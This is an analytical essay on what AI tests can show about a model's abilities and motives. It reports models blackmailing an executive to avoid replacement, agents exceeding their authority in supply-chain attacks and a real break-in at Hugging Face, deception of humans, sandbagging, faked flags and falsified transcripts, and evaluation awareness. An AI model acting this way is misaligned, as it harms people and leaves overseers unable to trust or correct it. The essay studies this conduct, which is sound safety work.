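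Smith's definition is more demanding, because it requires the system to take whatever actions it believes will work. Ryle similarly distinguished between acting from a motive and acting from habit. If someone blocked an agent's path to the right and opened a detour that started to the left, an agent that wanted to reach the right-hand side might take the detour, while one that kept running into the barrier would seem to have only a habit. A coding agent that tries one method after another until a program works comes much closer to what people usually mean by wanting something.

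It is also unclear what has the want when the system is a language model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues got both cautious and reckless behavior from the same weights by changing the instructions. If a want depends that heavily on the prompt, it belongs to the model together with its prompt, and "this model wants Y" is too broad a claim. The claim would be more accurate if the want persisted under many different prompts, including ones that discouraged it.

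On some theories, behaviour could never establish whether a system wants something. Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness, so a system that wasn't conscious would want nothing, however persistently it pursued a result. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning. On his view, a model whose weights no longer change might want nothing after release, even if it had wanted things during training. But an agent that would disable its off switch in most situations is dangerous whether or not it has a desire in either sense.

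The wording can still mislead people about what else to expect. Romero and colleagues warn that applying human measures to artificial systems can narrow researchers' view and suggest false causes. When a person scores high on need for power, others may expect ambition at work, resentment of rivals and perhaps a taste for flattery, because these often go together in people. The same answers from a model give no reason to expect the other traits, unless someone has checked that they go together in models too.

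## Is the difference between capability and motivation a difference between "some" and "all"?

Claims about ability and claims about conduct can each be existential or universal, and a claim about a motive doesn't quite fit either form. But people who test AI systems often say that tests can show what a model is able to do but not that it is safe. This makes it sound as if claims about capability were existential, so that one case can prove them, and claims about motivation were universal, so that no number of cases can.

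### Lower bounds and honeypots

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the common view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a model's success at a task conclusively establishes that it can do the task, which sets a lower bound on its abilities. They are much less hopeful about showing that a model is aligned, meaning that its propensities would not lead it to cause harm even in new situations. Testers can set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could do harm and apparently get away with it. If the model does harm, it is misaligned, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or it may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that honeypots can never provide robust evidence of alignment.

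Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, separated tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for the propensity to use them harmfully. They expected propensity tests to be harder to build, because a developer needs assurance that the model will behave well in a wide range of settings. For example, a model may say it doesn't object to being shut down but still resist when it gets a real chance.

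The view is still common. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) considers models that can detect signs of being tested, and concludes that "behavioral evidence alone cannot rule out conditional policies", such as behaving well only during tests. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had expected no model released that year to breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that the results showed the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits.

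AISI's caution points to a difficulty for the common view. A test that shows only the least a model can do leaves open what the model cannot do, which is also a question about capability.

### Ability and conduct

The distinction between ability and conduct is separate from the distinction between "some" and "all". Crossing them gives four claims.

| | At least one case | Every case |
|---|---|---|
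| Ability | "It can do X." One run that gives X proves this. | "It cannot do X." One run that gives X refutes this, but failed attempts don't prove it. |
| Conduct | "It would do X in some situation." One run that gives X in such a situation proves this. | "It would never do X." One such run refutes this, but good behaviour doesn't prove it. |

Most of the contrast between capability and motivation disappears when we compare claims of the same form. The common view compares "it can do X" with "it would never do X", which differ both in what they describe (capability or motivation) and in form ("some" or "all"). One success proves that a model can do X at least once, though whether "can" also requires reliability is a separate question. Similarly, one well-documented misdeed proves that a model would do X in some situation. A hundred failed attempts don't prove that it cannot do X, and a hundred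 good runs don't prove that it never would. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, likewise says that evaluations can confirm that a model has certain capabilities or shows certain behaviours, but cannot conclusively prove the absence of either.

A claim that a model cannot do something can be badly wrong, as a case from 2024 shows. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them.

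"It cannot do X" is a stronger universal claim than "it would never do X", because it also covers situations in which a tester orders the model to do X. Proving it by testing alone is therefore at least as hard.

The situation also limits what a single run proves. A run in which a model writes ransomware shows that this can happen in ordinary use only if the run was itself ordinary use, not if a tester ordered the model to write it.

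People probably link capability with "some" and motivation with "all" because of what they are worried about. If X is dangerous, the alarming claims are "it can do X" and "it would do X in some situation", and one case can prove either. The reassuring claims, "it can't do X" and "it wouldn't do X in any situation", are both universal. When an ability is useful, people need a universal claim about capability instead. One correct reading won't reassure a hospital that buys a model to read X-rays, because the hospital wants the model to read practically all of them correctly.

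Claims of the form "it wants X" don't fit in the table. As the example of the thirsty patient showed, someone can want something without always acting on it, so a single act neither proves nor refutes a want. A reported misdeed therefore raises three separate questions: whether the system did it, whether it tends to do such things, and what it was trying to achieve. In public arguments about AI misbehaviour, people often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

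### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is probably the best-known report of AI models misbehaving in a test. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main version, the instructions gave the assistant a goal, such as advancing American industrial competitiveness. The assistant could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

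Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, so each of these runs proves that the model would commit blackmail without being told to in at least one situation. The claim "It would never commit blackmail" is false of all five models, unless it excludes situations like this one.

The 96% is much weaker evidence of what the models tend to do, because it is the rate for one invented situation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that, according to the study's own supplementary materials, the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The rate also varied with whether the model said its situation was real. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which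 it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

It is even harder to say what motivated the models. They may have been trying to avoid replacement, or they may have been following their instructions, since they had a goal and blackmail was the only way left to pursue it. They may also have been continuing a story in which the affair was an obvious setup for blackmail.

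In Anthropic's comparisons, most models never committed blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced no threat, though a few occasionally did. So most were not simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they found. Either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement alone was enough to make at least some models misbehave. This counts against the idea that they were only pursuing an assigned goal, but it doesn't distinguish a wish to survive from a habit of finishing stories in the expected way.

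### Water birds and missing controls

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at AISI, compare research on scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers and the press were thrilled. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that a 16-sign "sentence" Nim produced was a string of requests for an orange.

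The chimpanzee Washoe did sign "water bird", but it was a mistake to treat this as evidence of a general ability to combine words without asking how often an animal that signs all day would produce a fitting pair by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in some well-known evidence of scheming. According to one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. In a study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might simply have played badly.

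Their other main complaint is about controls. In one study, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. This shows that a model can hide what it knows, but an obedient model with no aims of its own would have done the same. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss experiments in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, the result sounds sinister. They suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its behavior is just as inconsistent there, its inconsistency over shutdown is no evidence that it wants to survive.

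These criticisms weaken some claims more than others. A single documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and some researchers claimed no more than that. One team, which showed a model lying about insider trading, called the result an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. But anecdotes are poor evidence of a tendency, because people choose the most striking ones to report. Without a control, it is also very hard to tell one motive from another.

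Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster, whose behaviour on stage isn't evidence of his own desires and doesn't predict how he will act elsewhere. This is a good argument against inferring a motive from a role. It is less reassuring about what a model does, because an agent that plays a blackmailer with a working email account sends its victim a real threat.

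### Astra's unauthorised attacks

In September 2026, AISI published a finding that avoids several of these problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it security tests in a simulation and recorded how often it attacked software outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. In its attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

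AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, so the result applies to the model rather than the product OpenAI sells. The targets were also simulated, and Astra may have noticed signs of this and acted differently. AISI says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt such attacks elsewhere. AISI had already disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and in October it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. That incident proves that some AI agents would do such things to real targets, but not that Astra would.

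AISI compared models, so its figures give some evidence about tendencies. In these tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to exceed its authority. But OpenAI's tests ranked the two models the other way round. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was also significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls.

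Both rankings can be correct, because a model may be more careful than its predecessor in everyday work and less careful when its task is to break into computer systems. "Astra tends to overstep more than Sol" is neither true nor false until someone says in which situations. A company that wants help with spreadsheets should give more weight to OpenAI's figures (keeping in mind that OpenAI was testing its own product), and one that wants its network tested should give more weight to AISI's.

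Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission fits a model that cares about staying within its authority, but it also fits one that has decided to attack and wants an excuse.

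According to Help Net Security, AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited Astra to a list of local systems. Even with these clearer limits, Astra occasionally completed an attack, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test doesn't show Astra's motive, though. It may have been trying to complete its assigned task by any available route, without wanting to harm anyone.

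### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while taking a test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In the test, each agent had to hack into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the hack succeeded. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

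It is beyond reasonable doubt that some of the agents attacked. How strongly the agents tended to attack depends on which ones we count. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but about 58% of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

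The last figure is the most informative about what these agents did once they had the opportunity. But they were not a random sample, since most agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They also weren't independent, because they shared information and pressured one another. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and stayed out. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so METR's report cannot support a claim about what they tend to do in general.

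Accounts of the agents' motive changed within a month. In July, citing OpenAI, The Decoder wrote that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked.

The agents had already worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without hacking anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the reverse-engineered flags would have worked. Many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which also makes stealing solutions a poor explanation.

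Both motives explain the break-in, but the agents' other actions, which Ryle would have examined, fit METR's account much better. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information, which also counts against the idea that each agent wanted only a high score for itself.

METR could also read the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to falsify their transcripts wrote about fooling the automated scorer, but never about fooling people.

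This is better evidence of motive than the blackmail experiment provides, but it has weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how well a chain of thought reflects the process that produces a model's actions. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. METR also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and it says these tools are often unreliable. It could not run new experiments on the main model involved.

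Even if METR is right about the motive, we would still not know what the same model would do with no scorer to fool. It might behave perfectly, or it might have a broader motive, such as getting a good result by any means, and fooling scorers was just one example. METR has called for investigations into how such motives arise in training, which might help to show which possibility is right.

### "Models blackmail"

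*Agentic Misalignment* made it natural to say that AI models blackmail people. Linguists call a sentence like "models blackmail", which has no "some", "most" or "all", a generic. Whether a generic seems true doesn't depend only on how many cases fit it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only adult females do, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false even though most books are.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie studied generics about striking properties, especially dangerous ones. People readily accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does, and "sharks attack bathers", although very few sharks ever have. Leslie proposes that when a property is dangerous or appalling, people need only a few cases to apply it to the whole kind, provided the other members seem disposed to have it too. The habit is useful because it lets people avoid a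 danger before most members of the kind have caused harm.

A generic sentence like "models blackmail" can mislead people who don't know the evidence for it. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman studied this with invented animals in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). People often accepted a generic when well under 100% of the animals had the property, but people who heard only the generic assumed that nearly all of them had it. In the same way, someone can say "models blackmail" because of a test set in one invented office, and people who hear only that sentence can come to believe that every assistant would blackmail in any real office.

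Leslie's condition about the other members of the kind helps test such sentences. A mosquito without the virus is still the sort of insect that would pick it up and pass it on. Models from several developers committed blackmail in most of their runs in the same scenario, which is some evidence that the disposition is common among models of that generation. "Models blackmail" was therefore a fair warning in 2025, even though the experiment gave almost no evidence of how often a model would do it in ordinary use.

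Generics about one model need less caution in one respect than generics about a species, because all copies of a model have the same weights, whereas mosquitoes differ from one another. If one copy of Astra attacks an out-of-scope target, every other copy would have had the same chance of doing so in exactly the same situation. So we can learn more about a model from a single misdeed than we could about a species. We still don't know from that misdeed how large the chance was, or how much the situation could change before the chance fell to almost nothing.

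### What survives of the common view

The common view is right that safety often requires a universal claim about a model's conduct. Many dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are also useful, so developers will keep building models that have them. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Such a model is already known to be capable of extreme harm, so the remaining question is whether it would ever use its capabilities harmfully. Saying that it never would is a universal claim, and people need to know something about the model's motives to support that claim in untried situations.

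A critic could answer that safety need not depend on motives, because a company can restrict an agent's tools, keep it in a sandbox and monitor what it does. This is a strong answer because people can inspect a sandbox far more easily than a motive. But "nothing gets out of this sandbox" is also a universal claim, and the agents in July proved one such claim false. A company could also accept a low rate of misconduct instead of requiring that it never happen, which is reasonable for small harms but much less so for irreversible ones.

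The common view is also right that good conduct fits many motives. A model that wants to be helpful will behave well in a test, and so will a model that wants something else and expects to get it after release. Bad conduct usually fits fewer. Suppose that a model with harmless aims misbehaves in one test in a thousand, and that a model with a hidden harmful aim gives itself away in one test in a hundred. Each clean test multiplies the odds in favour of harmless aims by:

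0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009

One misdeed multiplies the odds of the hidden aim by ten. If the tests are independent, it takes about 254 clean ones to bring the odds back to where they were.

But the same calculation works for abilities. If an unskilled model solves a problem by luck once in a thousand attempts and a slightly skilled one solves it once in a hundred, one success again outweighs about 254 failures as evidence. Success also fits many explanations, including memorisation and cheating. Capability and motivation differ in how much the explanation matters. It often matters little for a dangerous ability, as with the memorised recipe for a nerve agent, but it matters a great deal for good conduct because it determines what the model will do when the situation changes.

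It also seems harder to fake a success than to fake good behaviour, because a model can't pretend for long to have a skill it lacks, but a model with a harmful aim can behave well by not acting on it. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered a coded form of an administrator's password in all 12 attempts, which nobody could do by guessing. Success is also easier to grade, since a stolen password either matches or doesn't. Judging conduct often takes another AI system, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such automated judges add biases of their own.

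The Hugging Face agents are the obvious objection, because they were trying to fake success. They produced correct flags without the required hack, and METR found falsified records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only in small-scale trials. Even Zero Energy was not quite the success AISI had planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

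A model can fake a success, but this usually takes skill. Working out how a test generates its flags, for example, is itself an impressive piece of hacking. Faking inaction takes almost no skill. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, just as it can hide an aim by behaving well. Deception therefore casts doubt on claims that a model cannot do something as well as claims that it never would.

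Testers can check whether a model is hiding an ability by training it on examples of the task and seeing whether its performance jumps. CeSIA notes that this method shows promise for revealing hidden capabilities but is not usable in tests for dangerous propensities. This is presumably because a tester who trains a model to do harm creates the tendency they were supposed to measure. Strong pressure and leading prompts are also legitimate ways to find out what a model can do, but they make the results poor evidence of what it would do if left alone.

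If skilled evaluators can retrain a model and use versions without safety training, while attackers can do neither, the evaluators' failure is good evidence that the attackers will fail too. This kind of evidence supports claims that a model "cannot" do something, but not claims that it "would never" do it. Barnett and Thiergart accept the inference from evaluators to attackers in principle for misuse by people, though they think current evaluations fall well short of what it requires. They don't think it works for a misaligned model acting on its own, because such a model might use its abilities better than any evaluator could. Training also needs examples, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.
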